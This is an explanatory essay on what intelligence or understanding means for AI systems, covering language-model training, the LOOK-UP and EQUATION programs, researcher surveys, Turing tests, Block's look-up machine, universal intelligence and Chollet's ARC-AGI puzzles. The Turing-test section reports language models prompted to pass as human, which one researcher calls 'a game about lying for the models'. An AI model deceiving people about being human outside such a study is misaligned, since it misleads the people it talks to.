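# What counts as intelligence or understanding in artificial systems

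## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine understands?

A language model is a computer program, built as a neural network, that learns to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and they can hold conversations, write software and match or outscore people on many science and mathematics exams. Their success has revived the old question of whether a machine can be intelligent or understand anything. Philosophers, psychologists, linguists and computer scientists give opposite answers, often about the same system and the same test results. They disagree partly about facts, because researchers still know little about what goes on inside these networks, but much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "understand" to mean different things.

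### How a language model works

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network does its task well.

The network works on numbers, so a separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common method that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The cuts need not fall where a linguist would put them. The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then updates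 the vector based on the surrounding text, using a mechanism called attention. If "baseball" appeared earlier, the vector for "bat" may lose features related to animals. Nearly all present language models are transformers, a type of network built around attention. The network uses the final vectors to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

Developers train the network on existing text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and developers adjust its weights so that the token that actually follows would have received a slightly higher probability. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the network should learn to put most of its probability on "be" after "To be or not to". Formally, it learns P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. Developers repeat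 this adjustment over collections of text that often run to trillions of words. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

The program generates text by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text, and running the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete.

Developers turn the base model into an assistant through further training. They first train it on examples of instructions with good responses. Then people rate its outputs, and another round of training makes the kinds of outputs they preferred more likely. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. They also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of providing examples to copy. The model attempts many problems, typically ones whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led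 to correct answers.

This description does not settle whether the system understands. Many people infer that a system that only predicts the next word cannot understand. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. People who make it overlook later training, which has aims other than predicting text, and treat the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann compare training with evolution, whose objectives amount to little more than survival and reproduction, but which produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. Rejecting the inference does not show that machines understand, because a simple objective could produce either rich inner workings or a vast stock of shallow tricks. Finding out which requires studying the trained network.

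### Which system, and understanding of what?

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) frames every question about whether a machine understands as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is its target, the thing to be understood. Both S and T can be interpreted in different ways. S has at least four readings, each with a parallel in the human case.

| What S stands for | A question about AI | A human parallel |
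| --- | --- | --- |
| Base system: a type of architecture or method | Do transformer language models understand language? | Does the human species understand language? |
| Trained system: one finished model with fixed weights | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? | Do the graduates of one language school understand English? |
| Embedded system: a trained model with tools, the internet or a person's guidance | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when someone prompts it through the steps? | Do graduates with pencil and paper understand formal logic? |
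| Distributed system: the model and its tools or user, as one unit | Do GPT-4 and its prompter, together, understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

Evidence for one reading of the question may be worthless for another. A proof about what transformers can compute applies to the whole architecture, while a test score applies only to one version of one trained model. If a person supplies the steps of a solution, a correct answer may be better evidence about the person than about the model. Commercial products make these distinctions harder to draw, because one product name can cover several models and settings, and the software chooses among them for each question.

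T needs the same care. "English" might mean the meanings of English words or English syntax, and a system could do well on one and badly on the other. The meaning of "understand" may even change with the target. Understanding gravity presumably means grasping how certain quantities depend on one another. A therapist who understands a patient seems to need something else, perhaps the ability to see the situation from the patient's point of view.

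### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Even when S and T are both fixed, much remains open, which Chen and colleagues illustrate with two small programs. Each takes a number of seconds and returns the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP finds the answer in a table of observations for a finite set of times. EQUATION calculates it from Newton's mechanics, using d = ½ × g × t², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface.

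On one test, LOOK-UP returns the right distance for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. EQUATION scores lower because its formula describes a fall without air friction.

Two scientists now examine the programs. Dr Benchmark (a benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems) thinks success on the test is at least part of what understanding is, and therefore ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode treats the score as an indirect sign of understanding and ranks EQUATION higher, because its formula captures something about the process that produced the data, namely that doubling the time quadruples the distance. In LOOK-UP, that relation is at best implicit in the entries. Neither scientist is wrong about the facts, and they would still disagree if they had every line of code and every test result, because they lack a shared account of what understanding is.

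Dr Decode's view belongs to the *model-based* accounts, on which understanding depends on a system's internal properties, such as its representations (internal states that stand for things) or algorithms. It is hard to say which internal properties count and to find reliable ways of detecting them. A system might also have the right internal properties but fail to use them. If research showed that someone's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, but the person kept misapplying the law, most of us would hesitate to say they understand it.

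That worry motivates *ability-based* accounts, on which understanding consists in what a system can do, such as making predictions, solving problems or answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Such an account need not favour LOOK-UP. If we ask both programs for the distance after 2.5 seconds, and the table has no entry for that time, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. If the ability that matters is generalisation, meaning success on new cases, then EQUATION does better, and someone who holds an ability-based account can agree with Dr Decode's verdict for a different reason. But it is unclear which ability EQUATION has shown, because good predictions for a vacuum are consistent with understanding falling objects in general and with understanding only medium-sized objects that fall in a vacuum.

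Chen and colleagues describe two extra requirements that either kind of account can adopt. One, which they call *etiology*, is that the model or ability must have a history that connects it causally to its target in the right way. Imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, from many conversations. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that conversations with her would have left the program in exactly the same internal state, but it has never dealt with her. We may be inclined to say that the program understands Alex but not Alex B., and only its history would explain the difference. LOOK-UP does surprisingly well on this requirement. If its entries are real measurements, it has a direct link to real falling objects, including the effects of air friction, though this target would be too narrow to call "gravity". The story doesn't specify where EQUATION came from.

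The other possible requirement is subjective experience, or *phenomenology*. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that the girl has not felt love, not that she misuses the word. This requirement helps little in the case of falling distances, and there is no accepted measure of experience for machines. Chen and colleagues also suspect that experience may be a cause of understanding rather than part of it. Perhaps only someone who has felt love can build an inner model of it, but the understanding lies in the model.

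They think the choice of account depends on what the system is for. Someone who wants a tool may care only about its abilities, while someone who studies a chess program to learn about chess will want to know what is inside it. History and experience plausibly matter more for a system that serves as a companion or therapist. They also give a five-step procedure for making a claim precise under any of the accounts.

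### Signs of understanding

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about whether performance *constitutes* understanding or is only *evidence* for it. A high reading on a thermometer is evidence of a fever, whereas the raised body temperature is the fever. On an ability-based account, performance can be the understanding itself. On a model-based account, even a perfect score is only evidence of understanding, so no new benchmark could settle their disagreement. The distinction can matter in practice. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who dispute whether a system understands anxiety, one citing its internal states, one its test scores, one its training history and one a theory of experience. Whether a clinic may use the system as a therapist could depend on whose evidence counts.

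Cognitive scientists also distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. The distinction matters just as much for ability-based accounts, because forty right answers do not amount to a general ability. Millière and Buckner treat performance as defeasible evidence of competence, meaning evidence that later findings can overturn.

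Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe how BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. One item argues that felons should have the vote, and that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The task is to choose which of two statements fits the argument: that grand theft auto is a felony, or that it is not. A research group found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right choice whatever the argument was about. When the group altered the items so that these cues no longer helped, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

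A failed test can also mislead, because the wrong answer can come from a gap in some ability other than the one being tested. Keller and Eisenmann describe tests of whether a model can track what other people believe. In one, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model has to infer that the person expects chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5, which had passed the original test, still answered that the person expected chocolate. He concluded that such models probably have no grasp of other minds. Pi and colleagues later found that many of these errors occurred because the models had not inferred that a person can see into a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared once the text said so. Both findings concern old models, but the lesson about tests still applies.

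### How divided researchers are

When Mitchell and Krakauer surveyed the debate, the systems in question were GPT-3, Google's PaLM and the new ChatGPT. One camp pointed to performance. The models matched or beat people on several tests of "language understanding", and they improved as their size and their training data grew. The other camp replied that text teaches a model the form of language and not its meaning: it can use the word "tickle" correctly, but it has never felt one. Sceptics also blamed the Eliza effect, the human readiness to see understanding in any machine that talks a little like us. (Eliza was a simple chatbot of the 1960s.)

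Mitchell and Krakauer linked humanlike understanding to concepts, which they took to be compact mental models of causes that people build from little data. They left three possibilities open. It may be a category error to say that a language model understands, because the model only relates words to other words. The models may form something like human concepts after all. Or their enormous stock of correlations may serve the same purpose as concepts, in which case "shortcuts" would be an odd name for them. In Chen and colleagues' terms, these are roughly an objection from history and experience, a model-based claim and an ability-based claim, which helps explain why the camps talked past each other.

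In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Respondents were split, 51% for and 49% against, on whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". These figures cover the 327 respondents who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of all researchers who met that criterion. Mitchell and Krakauer mistakenly attribute them to all 480 people who completed the survey. The question was also about a possible model, not an existing one, and left respondents to interpret "non-trivial" themselves.

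Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked more directly whether current systems are intelligent. Between November 2024 and January 2025 they surveyed 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields, and only 29% said yes. Answers varied by career stage. About 56% of students and 48% of postdocs said yes, while about 77% of senior researchers said no. Among computational linguists, about 86% said no.

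Yet only 36% of the respondents ticked language understanding as something that current systems lack. Højer and colleagues read this as a change since 2022, which seems to go beyond the evidence. The earlier question was about what some model could do in principle, and leaving a box unticked is only weak evidence that a respondent thinks current systems have that ability. About 47% did not tick embodiment either, even though ChatGPT has no body. The answers also describe the systems of late 2024, and newer ones are much more capable.

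Better models have not brought agreement. Academics at UC San Diego argued in 2026 that general intelligence has already arrived, Erika Johnson reports for the University of California. They object that industry leaders require perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which is more than anyone requires of an individual human. One of them, Leon Bergen, acknowledges that "we do not understand why we were successful".

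In September 2026 the magazine Undark published Sara Talpos's interviews with five experts on whether AI can ever match human intelligence, and most of them leaned towards no. In a commentary on *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, Stephen Downes (2026) says the experts usually start from the view that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally different. For the linguist Emily Bender, one difference is that humans attach meaning to words. Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, thinks the two kinds of intelligence are fundamentally the same. He complains that the experts never explain what makes the difference, and suspects that they don't know. He asks, for example, how humans attach meaning to words. His complaint has some force, because anyone who says that a machine lacks something humans have should be able to describe what humans have, and no description of meaning is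 generally accepted.

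## Would a machine that looked up every answer be intelligent?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought that defining the words in "Can machines think?" by their ordinary use would lead to settling the question with an opinion poll. He considered that absurd and replaced the question with a game.

Turing's game originally had three human players. An interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version that is now standard, the interrogator questions a person and a machine, and both try to pass for the human.

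The interrogator can neither see nor hear the players, so looks and voice do not matter, but the questions can be about anything. The sample questions in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. The imagined player declines to write the sonnet. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the player takes about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

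Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, summarise Turing's reasoning that if people cannot tell the machine from the human, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. Turing anticipated the objection that the game is unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in a way too unlike ours to pass. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. Passing is therefore supposed to be enough to show intelligence, even though failing proves little.

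### Language models play the game

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot included to check that interrogators could detect a weak chatbot.

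A basic prompt told the models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave some background on the game and recent news. A longer prompt added the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows the share of rounds in which the interrogator took the machine for the human, which would be 50% if interrogators were guessing.

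| Machine | Prompt | Students | Prolific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% |

In earlier three-party tests, interrogators had identified older language models more than 90% of the time. GPT-4.5 beat the real people in both groups when given the persona, but did not do significantly better than ELIZA without it. Jones and Bergen then ran 396 fifteen-minute games with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which its developer had withdrawn. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

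The interrogators rarely asked the kind of question Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They tended to be right when they chose a witness as the human because it *didn't* know something, so the wrong sum in Turing's example would still be a good tactic. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". Jones and Bergen suggest that the game tests humanlikeness rather than intelligence, and that a player's success depends on how well it fits the interrogator's idea of a human.

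Jones and Bergen don't think the models win by tricks alone, because a model has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. But if interrogators share a mistaken idea of how machines write, a trick that exploits the mistake will beat real people too. Something like this happened when Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the judges to identify the model, since models have less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday Finnish is very different from the formal language. They had the model write its own role prompt so that their skill at prompting would matter less.

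In 36 games, the judges picked the human 17 times and the machine 16 times, and were unsure 3 times. In 23 exchanges, judges cited colloquial language as a sign that the writer was human, and they were right in only 2 and wrong in 15. The sample is small, and judges with a moderate ability to spot the human might have produced the same result. The test also lacked a weak program like ELIZA, which could have shown whether the judges could catch any machine at all. But the exchanges about colloquial language do show that a machine's style can lead judges to pick it over a real person.

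### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could pass as human with anyone, whatever they asked, and still not be intelligent.

He first made the opposing view as strong as he could. A definition of intelligence should not depend on human judges, who may fall for simple programs or reject an intelligent machine for its odd style. So Block granted, for the sake of argument, that we can say which replies are sensible without consulting a judge. Nor should the definition depend on what a system happens to do, since an intelligent person may be paralysed or have a reason to play dumb. The resulting view defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. ("Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others.) His argument against it has five steps:

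1. If the definition is right, anything with this capacity is intelligent.
2. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour. In principle, a team of programmers could list all those in which one party's replies are sensible.
3. A simple machine could use the list to converse. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three, and so on. It therefore has a sensible reply to everything.
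4. The machine is not intelligent. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The test's one-hour length doesn't matter, because a longer test only needs a longer list. Any list has to end somewhere, but people have limits too, and nobody could sit a five-hundred-year test.

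Block's machine is a harder case than LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, which had no answer for times it didn't list. Block's table covers every question that could be asked within the time limit, so none would expose it. Chen and colleagues expect any account of understanding to help explain what, if anything, is wrong with a look-up table. They think Block's example fits current worries about "mere retrieval" better than John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person answers in Chinese by following instructions.

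Block claims only that one kind of inner process, finding a stored reply, is not enough for intelligence. He leaves open what intelligence does require. He has no doubt that Martians who traded with us and made films we enjoyed would be intelligent, even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

### The size of the table

Step 2 requires a very long list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 1,000 tokens is

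50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ (10⁴·⁶⁹⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

Even without the gibberish, which makes up most possible strings of words, there are far too many conversations to store. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of 100 sentences. The machine could save space by storing a branching tree with just one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. Then only the interrogator's fifty sentences multiply the entries, and the total falls to about 10⁷⁵⁰. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a machine that used one atom per entry would run out at the interrogator's sixth sentence.

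One reply to Block is therefore that no such machine could exist. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built this point into his version of the definition of intelligence, which Block discusses. He defined intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion, in which every extra step multiplies the resources needed.

Block answers that this concedes his point, since it places a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also finds the condition unclear. If it requires a method that never leads to a combinatorial explosion, humans may fail, because our own methods may only postpone one. If postponing it is enough, some trimmed-down look-up machine may qualify. He also imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and so replies exactly as you would. This method need not explode, and Block thinks the computer would not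 be intelligent, though he admits that he has not fully argued for this. The example is less convincing than the look-up table, because such a detailed simulation might reproduce whatever organisation makes a brain think.

The size of the table matters to what we can infer from a test, even if Dennett's amendment doesn't save the definition. If a machine of ordinary size answers free questions sensibly for an hour, we know without opening it that it doesn't store a reply to every possible conversation. It must *compress*, producing many replies from a much smaller store, as EQUATION replaces an endless table with one formula. To do this well, it has to use regularities in language and in the things people talk about.

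The strength of this inference depends on the test. A table that covered only the sentences interrogators are likely to use would be far smaller than one that covered every possible sentence. Block describes a hybrid machine that combines relatively few stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. It would only need to do as well as most people, who get bored and ramble. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, a typical conversation had eight messages, much of it small talk, and ELIZA won 23% of the time with tricks alone. An hour of questioning by a determined expert would be much more informative.

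### Whose intelligence is it?

Another reply is that the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the table, and Block agrees. If the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. But he argues that a machine with general methods of learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, just as ours is our own even though we owe it to our parents. He compares the table to a man, Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones seems to play brilliantly, but the games are no evidence that he is any good at chess.

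Authorship can't fully explain why the machine is unintelligent, however. Block points out that if the same machine came into existence by a cosmic accident, nobody would have written its replies, and it would be just as unintelligent. He thinks it lacks a certain richness in how it processes information, though he wishes he could say more about what that richness is.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He compares it to a man who woos someone by reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. The comparison suits a table that programmers wrote, but it is harder to apply to the accidental table, because nobody supplied its answers. Also, to find out whether a fluent speaker is reciting, we have to ask where the words come from, which is close to what Block wanted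 to establish.

One could also reject step 4. We normally judge intelligence by what people say and do, so perhaps a machine with a sensible reply to everything is intelligent, however it works. Dr Benchmark, who ranks LOOK-UP above EQUATION, could take this view. It is consistent, but it makes it hard to explain why we change our minds about Jones once we learn his method. It also suggests that someone who had memorised enough Chinese replies without knowing what any of them meant would show intelligence of their own in every Chinese conversation.

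Still, intuitions about a machine larger than the universe deserve some suspicion. Block himself warns that intuitions about related cases are easy to manipulate. The philosopher William Lycan observed that if you were the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, watching the other molecules bounce about, you might find it absurd that this amounted to anyone's experience. Block thinks the lookup table is a safer case because we can trace the intuition to the simplicity of the machine's processing.

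If step 4 stands, the argument works against a definition even if the machine is possible only in principle, because a definition has to hold in every possible case. A definition of life, for example, would fail if it implied that paper clips are alive. But the argument does not show that passing a long, searching test is weak evidence of intelligence in the actual world, where no complete table could exist. It also does not show that any real machine is unintelligent, since that would require showing that the machine works like the table.

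### Is a language model a look-up table?

No language model contains Block's table. LLaMa-3.1-405B, for example, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, a common format, they take up about 6.5 trillion bits, or 810 gigabytes, far too few to hold the table's 10⁷⁵⁰ entries. The weights are also small compared with the training text. If that text had, say, three trillion words, the model would have about two bits of storage per word, while singling out one token among 50,000 takes nearly sixteen. The model could not store the text as a plain list, so it would have to compress it or discard most of it.

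This calculation gives only an upper limit on storage, and experiments are needed to find out how much a model really memorises. Millière and Buckner cite Morris and colleagues (2025) for the claim that the capacity to memorise is bounded, and Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) for evidence that models produce text found nowhere in their training data. For both reasons, Millière and Buckner deny that language models are literally machines of Block's kind, though they accept that models memorise some passages word for word.

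But new text is easy to produce. Most long sentences are new, and ELIZA made new ones by swapping "you" and "I" in whatever the user had typed. Block's hybrid, which combines a modest store of answers with a set of tricks, is therefore a more serious comparison than the complete table. Many sceptics think language models are similar, doing well close to examples they have memorised and badly elsewhere. Counting possible conversations can't refute that view, but tests on unfamiliar problems might.

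It is also less clear whose intelligence a language model displays. No programmer thought of its puns in advance, but it learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and further training favoured replies that people liked. Block says that a performance misleads us *to the degree* that it merely echoes the intelligence of another system, which leaves room for intermediate cases. A model that repeats a joke from its training text is like Jones, who relays moves between two grandmasters. If the model solves a problem that nobody has posed before, using general methods it acquired in training, the intelligence is the model's by Block's standard.

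## Is intelligence skill, generality or speed of learning?

Block argued that looking up replies is not enough for intelligence, but he did not say what would be. AI researchers need a more definite answer to judge whether one system is more intelligent than another and whether their field is making progress. The definitions they have proposed can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

### Success in all possible environments

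In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) started from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and noticed that many describe someone pursuing goals in surroundings they do not fully know. They condensed these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a rat or a program. An environment is anything that reacts to those actions, such as a maze or a game of chess. It also sends the agent numerical rewards, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Rewards let a tester set a goal without explaining it in words, much as food lets a trainer teach a dog.

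The formula for an agent's universal intelligence adds up its success in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment μ.
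- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ on some chosen computer, the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for more.

Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they think intelligent agents use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, if an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

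Suppose only two environments exist, both adapted from examples in *Universal Intelligence*. In the switching game, the agent presses one of two buttons each round, and round k gives a reward of 2^(−k) if the button differs from the previous one. The first round can't give a reward, so an agent that always switches gets 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 in total. In the slide game, the agent starts at the foot of a playground slide and can rest or climb. Resting in round k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but the agent slides down in the next round, and sliding in round k gives 2^(−k). An agent that always rests gets 1/16 in total, while one that climbs whenever it can gets 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

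Suppose the shortest programs for the switching game and the slide game are 3 bits and 5 bits long, which is unrealistically short but keeps the arithmetic simple. The games then have weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that remembers its last move but never looks ahead switches perfectly in the switching game and rests in the slide game, so its universal intelligence is 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/32 × 1/16 ≈ 0.064.

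| Agent | Switching game | Slide game | Υ | Υ if the program lengths swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remembers, never looks ahead | 1/2 | 1/16 | 0.064 | 0.023 |
| Looks ahead, never remembers | 0 | 1/3 | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| Does both | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.073 | 0.057 |

The last column uses a different reference machine, on which the slide game has the shorter program. The agent that does both still comes first, but the other two swap places. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could affect the ranking, but they expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

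*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. Leike and Hutter consider AIXI, a purely theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score by design, and an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action and full reward after any other. On a reference machine that gives this environment almost all of the weight, AIXI scores close to zero. A similar construction gives a near-maximum score to an agent that does nothing. Hutter had helped to invent the measure, but he and Leike conclude that it is "entirely subjective". The machines in these proofs are contrived, but nobody has found a principled way to say which machine is the natural one.

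*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify giving simpler environments more weight. Without that justification, it is hard to see why success in a simple game should count for more than success in a hospital.

There is also the practical problem that nobody can calculate the universal intelligence of a chatbot or a person, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that they offer a definition, not a test. They compare it to randomness, which has a good definition and useful tests even though nobody can check a sequence of numbers for every possible pattern. They suggest trying an agent on a large sample of environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal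 Intelligence Measure*.

Legg and Hutter's measure does not rule out Block's look-up machine. If a machine succeeds in a huge range of environments, they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. One of Leike and Hutter's proofs uses such a table. It stores what AIXI would do for a large number of opening moves, and it scores almost as well as AIXI because later rewards add so little. Legg and Hutter also leave efficiency out of their definition. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it *more* intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

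### Skill that money can buy

Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it could only play chess. Deep Blue won without the general abilities to plan, remember and learn that humans use in chess. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet explains that people had expected more from it because they assumed a machine would need those abilities too.

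Chollet says developers can "buy" skill in two ways. They can build their own knowledge into the system, for example by working out how to solve a type of IQ question and writing the solution as a program. Or they can supply so much training data that the system has seen something close to every situation it will face. With that much data, a table that finds the nearest stored example and copies its answer could play any video game well. Neither method makes the system better at anything else. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice, could only play a version with 16 characters, while the full game has more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

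Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some technicalities, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Skill is how well the system performs after training, and value is how much we care about the task. Priors are the share of a good solution that the system contains before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while it learns. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system can't get from its priors or by repeating what worked in training. If the test only repeats the training, the generalisation difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit.

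Suppose two programs both score 90% on the same unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds of practice and the other after a hundred. Both start with priors of 0.1, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5, the value is 1, and each round adds 0.04 of experience as long as the program can still learn from it. The fast learner gets 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.90, and the slow one gets 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 4.0) ≈ 0.11. By Chollet's measure, the fast learner is therefore about eight times as intelligent, despite the equal game scores. Playing another ninety rounds would not lower its result, because rounds that teach it nothing new add no experience.

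Chollet's definition differs from Legg and Hutter's in how it treats prior knowledge. Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's measure, rewards quick learning because an agent that learns slowly misses early rewards, but an agent that knows everything from the start does better still. In Chollet's formula, knowledge that an agent starts with counts against it. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster, while the adult can do more, and people use the word "intelligence" for both abilities.

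Chollet rejects measuring intelligence across all possible environments and would instead measure AI on tasks that matter to humans. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb but could not survive on Venus, and human thinking is similarly specialised. People are good at finding a short route between points on a map, for example, but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. Chollet's approach looks reasonable after Leike and Hutter's results, because a supposedly universal measure also reflects a point of view, through the choice of reference machine.

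Chollet's own formula is no easier to calculate. Like Legg and Hutter's, it measures information by the length of the shortest program, and nobody knows how to find that for a real system. He also says that his definition is meant to be useful, not the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, supports the definition but questions whether everything we mean by intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning.

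### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a set of puzzles to go with his definition. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet avoided language and school knowledge, and assumed only that solvers have a basic sense of number and space and understand that the world contains lasting objects and agents with goals. He takes this knowledge to be innate, following a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge.

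The puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder set of the same kind is called ARC-AGI-2. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as versatile as a human.) Scores on both sets stayed low for a while and then rose quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, the best models scored about 3% in May 2025. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on a private set of puzzles, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). In 2026, the top scores passed 90%.

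ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games. A player has to explore, work out the goal and make a plan, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The preview games described in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) had eight to ten levels, and each new level added new mechanics. A program could take up to 96,000 steps on one game, and the number of actions mattered only as a tiebreaker. The full version compares the number of actions with the number humans need, so trying everything is no longer a good strategy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats this "action efficiency" as a measure of how efficiently a player learns.

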